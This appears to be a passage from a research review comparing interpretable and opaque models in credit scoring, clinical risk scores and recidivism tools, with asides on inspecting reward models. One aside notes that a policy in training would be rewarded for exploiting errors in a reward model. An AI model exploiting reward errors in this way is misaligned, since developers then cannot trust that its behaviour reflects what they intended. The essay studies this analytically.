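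That last result shows how strict their standard is. An explanation must rule out some behaviour with certainty, whereas most lenders would be happy with a rule that holds for 99% of their applicants. The standard seems better suited to reward models, because training against them can make the exceptional 1% of responses common.

Recent work has also corrected one common use of SHAP. Scientists often average the size of a feature's SHAP values over many records and discard the feature if the average is small, which would be a mistake in the ring example. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that the practice becomes sound if the analyst first shuffles each column of the data table separately. The shuffled table includes the unusual combinations that SHAP uses in its calculations, so the average no longer misses a dependence that appears only in those combinations. The guarantee covers KernelSHAP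 as people run it in practice, even when it approximates Shapley values poorly. It requires a table with columns, which free text lacks.

Even uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data or debugging, as Günther and colleagues accept.

### Do people catch the mistakes of a model they can read?

A faithful explanation is not enough if readers fail to use it, and the same is true of an interpretable model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some participants saw the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. In the first three experiments, the model used either two features or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments with the same predicted prices, so any difference in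 behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, but they didn't follow them more closely than people given the opaque eight-feature model followed theirs. Following the model more closely would have helped them on ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate than the participants.

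The researchers also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the model badly overpriced because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see that weight corrected the price less than those who could not. The result was the same in the second experiment, which scaled prices down to typical American levels.

In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, it returned, except among participants who were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people had so much to look at in the weights that they overlooked how unusual the apartment was.

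The participants were members of the public judging one apartment at a time, whereas the people reading a reward model would be developers looking for faults in it. The study is more encouraging about that use, because the researchers designed the misleading apartment by reading the model and seeing from its large weight on bathrooms where it would go wrong.

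## What does lending show?

Banks scored borrowers with readable formulas long before machine learning, and many lenders have hesitated to adopt opaque models because they must be able to justify a rejection. Researchers have used real credit records to test how well a readable model performs compared with opaque ones, and whether commercial explanation tools for lenders work.

### A readable credit model

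In 2018 the Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), which produces the best-known American credit score, ran a public competition called the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge. FICO gave entrants anonymised records of about 10,000 homeowners who had applied for a line of credit secured on their home. Each record held 23 features from credit bureau files, such as the average age of the applicant's accounts. Entrants had to build an explainable model that predicted whether a borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years of opening the account. About half of the borrowers did, so predicting the same outcome for everyone would be right about 50% of the time.

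*An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that people could read, rather than an opaque one with an explanation added. The team, based largely at Duke University and including Rudin, entered it in a competition and won a FICO Recognition Award. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) sets out the whole calculation.

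Their two-layer additive risk model first converts each feature into points. One feature is the external risk estimate, a single number that combines several markers of risk, with higher values meaning a safer borrower. The model awards

- 0.782 points if the estimate is below 64
- 0.748 points if it is below 71
- 0.595 points if it is below 76
- 0.768 points if it is below 81
- −1.094 points whenever the file contains an estimate.

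An applicant with an estimate of 33 meets all five conditions and gets 1.799 points, while one with 78 meets only the last two and gets −0.326. Because the points for the four thresholds can't be negative, a worse estimate can't lower the predicted risk. The team imposed the same kind of constraint on every feature for which the dataset specified a direction. Without this constraint, a model might assign higher risk to a longer credit history, which a lender would struggle to defend to a rejected applicant.

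The team sorted the 23 features into ten groups, called subscales, such as delinquency and length of credit history. For each subscale the model adds up the points and a constant, then applies the logistic function σ. The result, r_k, is the probability of default judging by those features alone. A second layer combines the ten probabilities:

risk = σ(b + α_1 r_1 + α_2 r_2 + … + α_10 r_10)

The weights α cannot be negative and each r_k lies between 0 and 1, so a subscale can never add more than its weight, however extreme the applicant's record.

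One applicant in the team's online demonstration had a predicted risk of 95.2%. Delinquency contributed 1.973 to the sum in brackets, and length of credit history contributed 1.947. The software gives reasons for a score by picking the subscales that contributed most and then the largest items within each. One reason it gave for this applicant was that their accounts were on average no more than 48 months old. These reasons are terms in the calculation that produced the score, so no second model is needed to supply them.

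The model's external risk estimate is less transparent. A reader can see exactly how many points the model assigns to it but not how it was calculated, so it resembles a reward model's helpfulness rating.

Chen and colleagues compared their model with opaque ones, including neural networks and XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. They trained each opaque model twice, once on the original features and once on features cut into steps like those above. Accuracy on new cases, averaged over ten ways of splitting the data, was as follows.

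| Model | Features cut into steps | Original features |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% | – |
| XGBoost | 73.2% | 70.9% |
| Neural network, two layers | 73.1% | 68.4% |
| Neural network, eight layers | 72.2% | 67.4% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 69.9% |

The readable model's lead over XGBoost is small compared with the variation of about two percentage points between splits, so the two models are best treated as tied. The constraints on direction did not measurably reduce accuracy.

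Cutting the features into steps helped the opaque models too. Decision trees normally find their own thresholds, so XGBoost's gain of 2.3 points suggests the dataset was too small for it to find good ones, or that the team could have tuned it better. Careful preparation of the inputs mattered more than the choice between a readable and an opaque model, much as Rudin would expect.

### The economic case for complex models

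Other research on lending finds that simplicity has drawbacks. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, ask when a regulator should insist on a model it can read completely. They imagine a lender who wants the most accurate predictions possible and a regulator who wants something slightly different, such as a smaller gap in scores between ethnic groups. The lender's model is too complicated for the regulator to read, but the regulator can see a summary of it, the coefficients from a linear regression of the model's predictions on a few chosen variables.

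The regulator can either restrict the lender to linear models with a few variables, which gives the regulator complete control, or allow any model and dictate the coefficients in the summary. In the second case, the lender will comply with those coefficients and choose the rest of the model to suit itself.

Let f_L be the lender's ideal prediction for an applicant, f_R the regulator's, x the variables in the summary and z the variables in the simple model. If both sides measure their losses by squared error, the regulator does better by allowing complex models exactly when

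min over β of average[(f_L − f_R − x·β)²] < min over β of average[(f_R − z·β)²]

The left side is the part of the disagreement that the summary misses, and the right side is the part of the regulator's ideal score that a simple model misses. Restricting models to simple ones makes sense only if the disagreement is harder to describe than the ideal score.

Suppose the lender and the regulator disagree only about applicants with a home equity line of credit, which suggests reliability in good times and risk in a recession. If the summary includes that variable, the regulator can set its weight and let the lender predict everything else as well as it can. But if the summary covers only past defaults, the lender will keep using home equity credit in its own way, and the regulator can't stop it.

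Using a simple model can even create a conflict. A hospital and a software vendor may agree about every patient's risk but care about different groups of patients. With enough data, a flexible model can be accurate for everybody, so they have nothing to argue about. A simple model has to be less accurate for some patients, and they will disagree about which ones.

Blattner and colleagues tested the theory on about 300,000 American credit files from 2012, with 518 variables. The complex model was XGBoost, and the simple one was a linear regression on five variables. Without restrictions, the lender's complex model approved applicants from the ethnic majority 4.55 percentage points more often than minority applicants. The simple model reduced the gap to 1.79 points but increased the average squared error from 0.093 to 0.110. Dictating a five-variable summary of the complex model produced a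 smaller gap and a lower error than using the simple model. When the summary used the variables that best predicted ethnicity, the gap was 0.04 points and the error was 0.103. A general-purpose summary, made from the variables that best predicted repayment, left a gap of 0.87 points.

In another exercise, the regulator cared only about accuracy in a recession. The regulated complex model had a lower error than the simple one in the recession (0.156 against 0.196) but a higher error in good times (0.125 against 0.104). This was better for the regulator but worse for the lender, who gives good times 80% of the weight. On that weighting, the error was 0.131 for the complex model and 0.123 for the simple one. Blattner and colleagues nevertheless present complex models as better for both sides.

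Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, report a similar loss of accuracy with a simpler model in a study with FinRegLab, a non-profit research centre. They measured how often a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen borrower who defaults than to one who repays (the AUC). XGBoost with 652 features achieved 0.871, while a logistic regression with 44 features achieved 0.820. This means the simpler model ranked 18% of such pairs wrongly, compared with 13% for XGBoost.

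These results are stronger evidence against simple linear formulas than against interpretable models in general. Neither study included a model with steps and subscales like the one from Duke. In the FICO data, cutting the features into steps raised the AUC of logistic regression from 0.771 to 0.801, so similar preparation might have recovered some of the lost accuracy here. But 652 features and hundreds of thousands of records give a complex model more to work with than the FICO dataset did, and even an interpretable model would be hard to read if it used hundreds of features.

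The theory also relies on the regulator knowing what the disagreement is about. A regulator worried about ethnic gaps can choose the variables that reveal them, whereas a developer often doesn't know in advance how a reward model will differ from what they intended. The theory's lender is also a fairly harmless opponent, since it fills in the unregulated part of the model with its best predictions. But a policy in training would be rewarded for exploiting any errors in that part.

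### What the law asks for

American and European law gives rejected applicants a right to reasons, without requiring lenders to use a model that anyone can read in full.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act require lenders to send an adverse action notice stating the principal reasons for refusing credit or offering worse terms. As Blattner and Spiess explain, regulators discourage giving more than four reasons and prescribe no single method for finding them. A lender may compare the applicant with the average applicant or with people who were barely approved, and the choice can change the reasons given. For example, if a rejected applicant has two late payments, the average applicant also has two, and those barely approved have none, late payments would be a reason for the rejection only under the second comparison.

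In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2022) confirmed that lenders must give applicants specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms. According to Blattner and Spiess, its guidance also reminded lenders to validate the accuracy of explanations that only approximate a model. Further guidance (CFPB, 2023) said that lenders may not tick a reason on the agency's sample form if it doesn't accurately describe why they rejected someone. The agency withdrew both documents on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The two Acts still require lenders to give reasons, but the agency's explicit warning about unfaithful explanations is no longer in effect.

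European law reached a similar position through data protection. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union on case C-203/22, describes a customer in Austria who could not get a mobile phone contract. The operator had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation that would let them understand and challenge the decision.

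Under the EU top court's ruling, a company must describe the "procedure and principles" behind a credit decision so that people can tell which of their personal data it used, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). A company that considers some of the information a trade secret must tell an authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests. The company can't refuse to explain simply by claiming secrecy, but it doesn't have to hand over its algorithm. An explanation made after training could satisfy the ruling if it is accurate and understandable.

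The EU's AI Act goes further by regulating the system itself. It classes the assessment of people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use and requires developers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the lender to interpret their output. Developers can still choose an opaque model if they provide suitable explanations. The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's federation, gives the new date for credit scoring as 2 December 2027. In late 2026, European applicants therefore depend mainly on data protection law for explanations.

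### Can explanation tools supply the reasons?

Blattner and Spiess tested whether available tools can find the reasons American law requires lenders to give. They took 3,000 applicants whose default risk XGBoost had estimated at above 10% and treated them as rejected. Companies that sell explanation tools then named four features driving each rejection, and the researchers did the same with open-source tools, including versions of LIME and SHAP.

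Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers checked the answers indirectly. They tested whether the model would also reject other applicants with similar values on the four features. They also measured whether improving those four features in an applicant's file lowered the predicted risk more than improving random features or features closely correlated with the four.

Some tools passed both tests, even on complex models, but others did no better than picking features at random. All the successful tools used SHAP and chose the features with the largest positive values, the ones that raised the applicant's risk most. Tools that used LIME, or that ranked SHAP values by size regardless of sign, worked well on simple models but poorly on complex ones. If late payments add 8 percentage points to someone's risk and a long credit history subtracts 10, a tool that ignores the sign will list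 the long history first, even though it lowered the risk.

SHAP succeeded here at a different task from the one in the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, where it did little better than guessing. An adverse action notice compares an applicant with other people, as SHAP does, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues asked how a prediction responds to changes in one feature at a time.

The successful tools often identified different features for the same rejection, but much of this disagreement was about detail. For example, one tool might identify mortgage payments 30 days late and another those 60 days late. Most of the disagreement disappeared once the researchers grouped related features. A lender does the same when it turns technical features into the broad reasons on a notice, but the study couldn't test that step because the credit bureau had hidden the names of some features.

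Applicants may also want to know what they could do to get approved. The researchers asked companies to find changes that an applicant could feasibly make within a year. For complex models, improving a few features often wasn't enough to reverse the rejection, because these models spread their weight over hundreds of features. An applicant can therefore receive four accurate reasons for a rejection and still have no practical way to get approved. Simple models did better on this test, but Blattner and Spiess caution against treating that as an argument for simplicity, since a short formula may omit real ways of becoming creditworthy.

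Explanations were least useful for repairing a model. Some tools correctly identified features that accounted for much of the gap between ethnic groups. But when the researchers followed companies' advice to drop the worst few features, the gap hardly shrank and the predictions became significantly less accurate. Methods that included fairness in the training objective achieved much better combinations of fairness and accuracy. This supports building a desired property into a model from the start, but the property was fairness, which didn't require an interpretable model.

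### Meaningful inputs and a later outcome

Lending suits interpretable models well. The data are structured, and most inputs have a plain meaning. Lenders also find out later whether a borrower repaid, which lets developers test the parts of a model as well as the whole. Chen and colleagues trained each subscale separately to predict default, so anyone who doubts the delinquency subscale can check its predictions against whether borrowers defaulted.

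Even this check has a large gap, because lenders don't see whether rejected applicants would have repaid. In the training data that Blattner and Spiess used, 45% of the records had no outcome, mostly for this reason. If a model wrongly rejects a certain kind of applicant, the lender may never get the evidence needed to correct it.

Reward models for open-ended writing lack even a partial check of this kind. If a model rates a letter of condolence 4 out of 5 for tact, no later outcome comparable to loan repayment will show that the letter deserved a 3. Developers can only compare the rating with further judgments from people or other language models.

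## What do clinical risk scores show?

Doctors used readable risk scores long before machine learning, and one of the best-known arguments for interpretable models comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, a large American research project compared models for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how the project came to reject its most accurate models.

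### The asthma rule

Neural networks made the best predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. A less accurate program that learned if-then rules produced the rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. But a hospital that relied on this pattern to decide whom to send home would have withheld the intensive care that kept these patients' death rate low.

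The researchers knew several ways to remove the asthma pattern from the networks, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed fixing. If pregnant women also received more intensive care, for example, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing a single weight.

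Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and trained a more flexible readable model:

risk = σ(β_0 + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j))

Each f_j is a curve that shows how one feature, such as age, raises or lowers the risk. Each f_ij does the same for a pair of features, and a doctor can view it as a coloured map. The training program kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so the whole model has 56 graphs.

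The graphs again showed a lower predicted risk for patients with asthma. They showed the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. The heart rate graph showed a different problem, which was that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because hospital staff had treated these rates as normal and the dataset stored them as zero.

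Testing the model's accuracy would not have exposed the asthma problem, because the asthma patients in the test data had also received intensive care. Correcting the graph would probably make the model look slightly worse on that test. The data correctly recorded who died after the usual care, but the hospitals needed to know who would die without it. This kind of systematic gap between the labels a model learns from and the outcome its designers care about is called label bias. In the slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) points out that the uncorrected model would suit a health insurer and needs correcting only if doctors will use it to choose treatments.

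The case shows that people can find serious faults by reading a model, including faults that accuracy tests miss, but not that they will find most of them. Any doctor would question the asthma rule, but a wrong weight that looked reasonable could easily go unnoticed. Correcting one graph may also leave part of the error in place, since features such as wheezing carry some of the same information.

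The case is also weak evidence about accuracy. The original researchers chose the less accurate model because they thought it safer. The newer readable model had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and 0.843 for logistic regression. The old neural networks had scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on this dataset, which would put them roughly level with the readable model.

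### How a program learns a point score

Most clinical scores are simpler than 56 graphs. A doctor adds up a few whole numbers and looks up the total in a table. For CHADS2, a score for stroke risk, a panel of experts assigned one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two for an earlier stroke.

Other developers fit a logistic regression and round its weights. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) shows that this can work badly. For example, if three features each have a weight of 0.4, rounding reduces all three to zero, although a patient with all of them has e^1.2 = 3.3 times the odds of a patient with none. Some developers avoid this by multiplying every weight by the same number before rounding. That keeps patients in the right order but exaggerates their risks. With a multiplier of 5, a patient whose terms add up to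 1 (a 73% risk) gets a total of 5 (a 99% risk).

Ustun and Rudin's method, RiskSLIM, searches for good whole-number points directly. It minimises

(1/n) Σ log(1 + e^(−y_i s_i)) + C_0 × (number of features used)

where n is the number of patients and s_i is patient i's total, including a constant. The label y_i is +1 if the patient had the event, such as a seizure, and −1 if not. The points must be whole numbers within a small range, such as −5 to 5. The first part is the same loss that developers use to train reward models, applied to one patient's total rather than to the gap between two responses. C_0 is the price of each feature, like λ in Rudin's formula for rule lists.

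With 50 features and 11 possible values for each, there are 11^50 possible scores, far too many to try. RiskSLIM takes a large group of scores and calculates a limit below which none of their losses can fall. It does this by solving a simplified version of the problem that allows fractional points. If the limit is higher than the loss of the best whole-number score found so far, the program discards the group. Otherwise it splits the group and repeats the calculation on each part. Once no remaining group could contain a better score, the program has proved that its best score is optimal.

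Ustun and Rudin gave the program 20 minutes on each of six public datasets, with at most five features per score. It proved that its score was optimal on two of them. On the other four, it could not rule out a better score, which could have reduced the quantity being minimised by at most 3.5% to 27.8%, depending on the dataset. Its scores still usually ranked cases better than rounded scores did, and their predicted risks were more accurate.

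A proof of optimality helps developers diagnose a poor score. If no better score exists under their restrictions, they need to relax the restrictions or find better data. But the proof covers only the training data and its labels, so RiskSLIM could prove that a score with negative points for asthma was optimal.

### A seizure score that doctors can add up

Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017), in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, used RiskSLIM to build a score called 2HELPS2B. It is meant for seriously ill patients whose brain activity doctors are monitoring by electroencephalogram (EEG), because many of these patients have seizures with no outward sign. The data came from 5,427 recordings at three American hospitals. The score awards

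- 2 points for brief rhythmic discharges, which are short bursts of regular activity
- 1 point for any of three specified patterns, most of which affect one side of the brain
- 1 point if a repeating pattern occurs more than twice a second
- 1 point for isolated discharges of a kind associated with epilepsy
- 1 point if faster, sharper or rhythmic activity overlies a repeating pattern
- 1 point if the patient has had a seizure before.

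The published risks follow the formula risk = σ(points − 3). Suppose a patient has had a seizure before, and the EEG shows one of the three specified patterns repeating 2.5 times a second. The patient scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 points, so the risk is σ(0) = 50%. If brief rhythmic discharges then appear, the total rises to 5 and the risk to σ(2) = 88%.

*Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score* (Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues, 2020) tested the score on 2,111 new patients at six centres. The table compares the predicted risks with the share of patients who had seizures.

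| Points | Predicted risk | Original patients | New patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| 5 or more | 88% | 84% | 93% |

The average error in the predicted risks was 4.0%, within the 5% limit the researchers had set for reliable clinical use. The AUC was 0.804, compared with 0.819 in the original study. The researchers also calculated the score from only the first hour of each recording. Among patients with no points and no seizure in that hour, about 3% had a seizure within 72 hours, so the researchers suggest doctors can stop monitoring such patients after an hour. They recommend monitoring patients with two or more points for at least 24 hours. Because they worked from past records, they could not test whether patients do better when doctors follow this advice.

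Simplifying the model slightly reduced its predictive performance. In the original study, a logistic regression with 21 variables and unrounded weights had an AUC of 0.837. A version the doctors requested, with only four features and several other restrictions, had an AUC of 0.801, according to Ustun and Rudin. Neither study compared the score with an opaque model, so the full loss in performance may be larger.

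Adding up the points in 2HELPS2B is easy, but recognising the patterns in an EEG takes training. The EEG readers had to pass an examination, and earlier research had found that readers using the same standard definitions agree closely. A reward model that adds up ratings of helpfulness and honesty also depends on difficult judgements, but in 2HELPS2B trained people make those judgements, and a second neurologist can check them against the same recording.

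### Do simple scores match opaque models?

Intensive care units use scores to estimate which patients are likely to die. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients*, present GroupFasterRisk, a program that learns such scores from data. It can handle larger scores than RiskSLIM because it does not try to prove that they are optimal. It also returns many scores of similar accuracy, so doctors can choose the one that makes the most medical sense.

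The researchers trained it on 30,238 patients from one Boston hospital and tested it on more than 100,000 patients from other American hospitals. They compared it with scores already in use.

| Score | Variables | AUC at other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| GroupFasterRisk | 10 | 0.844 |
| OASIS | 10 | 0.805 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 15 | 0.859 |
| SAPS II | 17 | 0.844 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 40 | 0.864 |
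| APACHE IVa | 142 | 0.873 |

The new scores beat existing ones of similar size and came close to APACHE IVa with far fewer variables. But the existing scores are also sums of points or regression formulas, so the table mainly shows that better optimisation and newer data can improve a readable score. In a separate comparison with opaque models on the Boston data, random forests had the highest AUC, but used about a million parameters, compared with at most 82 for the GroupFasterRisk scores. Zhu and colleagues describe the two as comparably accurate, though the random forests' AUC was slightly higher.

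An experiment by Zhu and colleagues supports building medical knowledge into a model. Without restrictions, the program learned that patients in the deepest coma were at lower risk than patients in a somewhat lighter one. This pattern was in the training data, but it contradicts what doctors know. The researchers then required the risk to change in the medically expected direction for four variables. At the other hospitals, the AUC of the ten-variable score rose very slightly, from 0.840 to 0.844, so the restriction at least did not hurt performance.

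Readable scores can still perform poorly on new patients. When Zhu and colleagues trained a ten-variable score only on the 3,505 Boston patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, its AUC for sepsis patients elsewhere was 0.684, compared with 0.782 for the older SAPS II. They attribute the low result to the small training sample, since a ten-variable score trained on all the Boston patients reached 0.776.

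*A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression for clinical prediction models* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) is the broadest review, covering 282 comparisons of the two methods from 71 studies. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference in performance was zero. In the other 137, machine learning performed better, by about as much as the difference between an AUC of 0.75 and one of 0.81. Much of the apparent advantage of complex models may therefore come from flawed testing.

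The review supports Rudin's claim about structured data, with some limits. The typical study had only 1,250 patients and 19 candidate variables, which is little data for a complex model to learn from. An average difference of zero can also occur when real differences in opposite directions cancel out. The review also grouped models by method rather than readability, so its "machine learning" group included single decision trees, which people can often read.

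### Testing an opaque system by its results

None of these scores requires interpreting an image. The best support for Alex John London's view that medicine should put tested accuracy ahead of explanation comes from breast cancer screening, where opaque systems read x-rays. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. The AI system, a commercial product called Transpara (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*), decided whether one or two radiologists should read each x-ray and helped them spot cancers. In the other group, two radiologists read every x-ray without AI.

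Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly received a clear result. The trial's main measure was the number of cancers found between screenings, which include cancers that the radiologists had missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 and 93 women, given the group sizes in the ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial did show that AI was not substantially worse, which was its aim.

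This is better evidence of benefit than we have for any of the readable scores above, because the trial measured what happened when doctors used the system. Researchers could establish that it helped without following its calculations. But radiologists still read every x-ray, so the trial tested radiologists working with an opaque system, not the system alone. The trial also had no group of radiologists using an interpretable system.

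Such a system would probably have been less accurate, judging by research on a related task. Mirai is a neural network that estimates a woman's risk of developing breast cancer within the next five years from a mammogram. In *AsymMirai*, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) replaced Mirai's later stages with a simple comparison of matching areas in the left and right breasts, so a doctor can see which area raised the estimated risk. The AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.79 for cancer within one year, and from 0.71 to 0.66 for cancer within five years. The new model is still only partly interpretable, because a neural network turns the image into the features it compares.

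Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a sepsis warning system from Epic, a medical records software company, without waiting for evidence like the Swedish trial's. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the system on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The AUC was 0.63, although the company had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The system raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis.

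Epic's system was a form of logistic regression, so it was opaque mainly because the company kept its details secret. The Michigan researchers measured its failure rate without seeing the formula. Publishing the formula would have let outsiders look for faults sooner, but they would still have needed patient records to learn how often the system failed.

### Do explanations protect doctors from a biased model?

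If hospitals use opaque models, explanations might at least help doctors notice when one goes wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from written case descriptions and chest x-rays. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. For some cases the clinicians also saw a model's predictions, and half of the clinicians saw explanations that highlighted the parts of the x-ray behind each prediction.

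Some of the models were deliberately biased. For example, one gave every patient aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. The explanations for these models highlighted areas unrelated to the diagnosis, which should have warned the clinicians.

Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. A biased model lowered it from the same baseline by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations. The explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost, a difference that could be due to chance.

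These explanations only showed which parts of the image the model relied on. The experiment did not test a plain statement that the model was relying on the patient's age, which might have worked better. The clinicians were also judging one patient at a time, whereas the pneumonia researchers had examined a rule that applied to every patient and could ask doctors about it before anyone used the model. Developers who inspect a reward model before using it in training are more like the pneumonia researchers, provided its terms are as easy to understand as "has asthma".

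## What do recidivism tools show?

American courts and parole boards use risk scores to estimate whether a defendant or prisoner will commit another crime. One of the most widely used tools is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial product from Northpointe (now equivant). Agencies have assessed more than a million people with it since 1998, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Most of the research uses data from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), which matched the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with public criminal records.

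### A secret formula that may be simple

The COMPAS questionnaire has 137 items. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* gives two examples: whether the person's parents ever went to jail or prison, and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. The software produces one score from 1 to 10 for the risk of any new crime and another for violent crime. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

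Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, quote the formula for the violence score from the company's guide for practitioners. With numbered weights, it is

score = −w_1 × age − w_2 × age at first arrest + w_3 × history of violence + w_4 × education and work + w_5 × history of noncompliance

The last three terms are subscales that each combine several answers. The company keeps secret the weights and how it turns answers into subscales. But the model is a short weighted sum, much like the readable credit model from Duke, and Rudin thinks COMPAS would be interpretable if the company published it. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) report in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* that the company, in a later exchange, described the model as logistic regression on a small set of transformed features. Publishing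 it would therefore solve most of the problem.

Secrecy can also hide mistakes in a company's description of its own product. The formula in the company's guide has risk falling with age in a straight line. Rudin and colleagues checked this by finding the lowest raw score at each age in the Florida data. That score should belong to someone with no criminal record before the current arrest, so only age should affect it. The lowest scores fell by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, 0.032 a year up to 50 and 0.021 a year after that. The company replied that the guide was an informal description and that transformations of the variables were beyond its scope.

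### How often would a typing error matter?

Rudin's estimate that about 73% of forms contain a typing error assumes a 1% error rate per entry and counts every input on the form, but many of those errors would not affect the risk scores. Rudin and colleagues later accepted that the violence score uses at most 26 of the 137 items. At the same error rate, the chance of an error in at least one of 26 items is about 23% (1 − 0.99^26). equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* puts the number of inputs at six and describes most of the others as measures of a person's needs, though the company may be counting each subscale as one input.

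A parole board denied parole to Glenn Rodríguez after someone made a mistake on his COMPAS form. He found the mistake but could not show that it had changed his score, because he had no access to the formula. In California, staff mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a very simple scoring system, and the defendant was released and murdered a bystander before his trial. People can still enter the wrong number into a short, published formula, but anyone can work out what score the right number would have given.

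### Three rules that match COMPAS

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, asked whether a readable model could predict as well as COMPAS. Their program, CORELS, produced this list for the Broward County data:

- If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
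- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS minimises the share of people misclassified plus a penalty for each rule, the same objective that Rudin uses for rule lists. It builds each list from the top, choosing from a fixed set of conditions. The first rule that fits a person decides the prediction, so later rules can't correct an earlier rule's mistakes. The total for any list is therefore at least the share of people its opening rules misclassify plus the penalties for those rules.

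Suppose each rule adds 0.01 to a list's total, and the best complete list so far has a total of 0.35. If two opening rules misclassify 34% of the people in the data, any list that begins with them must total at least 0.34 + 0.02 = 0.36, so the program can discard all those lists without trying them. It also rejects rules that apply to too few people to offset the 0.01 they add, and when several openings differ only in the order of their rules, it keeps only the most accurate. Once it has examined or discarded every possible list, it has proved that none is better than the best one it found. According to Rudin, this takes less than a minute for the Broward data.

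The proof applies only to lists made from those conditions, with that penalty per rule, on the training data. Angelino and colleagues also tested the lists on records left out of training, where the lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%. More complicated methods such as random forests did no better.

Anyone reading the list can find odd results. For example, it predicts an arrest for a 20-year-old man with no prior offences but not for a 20-year-old woman with three. Rudin and colleagues present it as an example of a model that people can criticise because they can see what it computes, and don't recommend using it. Angelino and colleagues also warn against basing policy on such lists, because the objective gives every mistake the same weight. Detaining someone who would have stayed out of trouble counts as much as releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime.

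### Can untrained people do as well?

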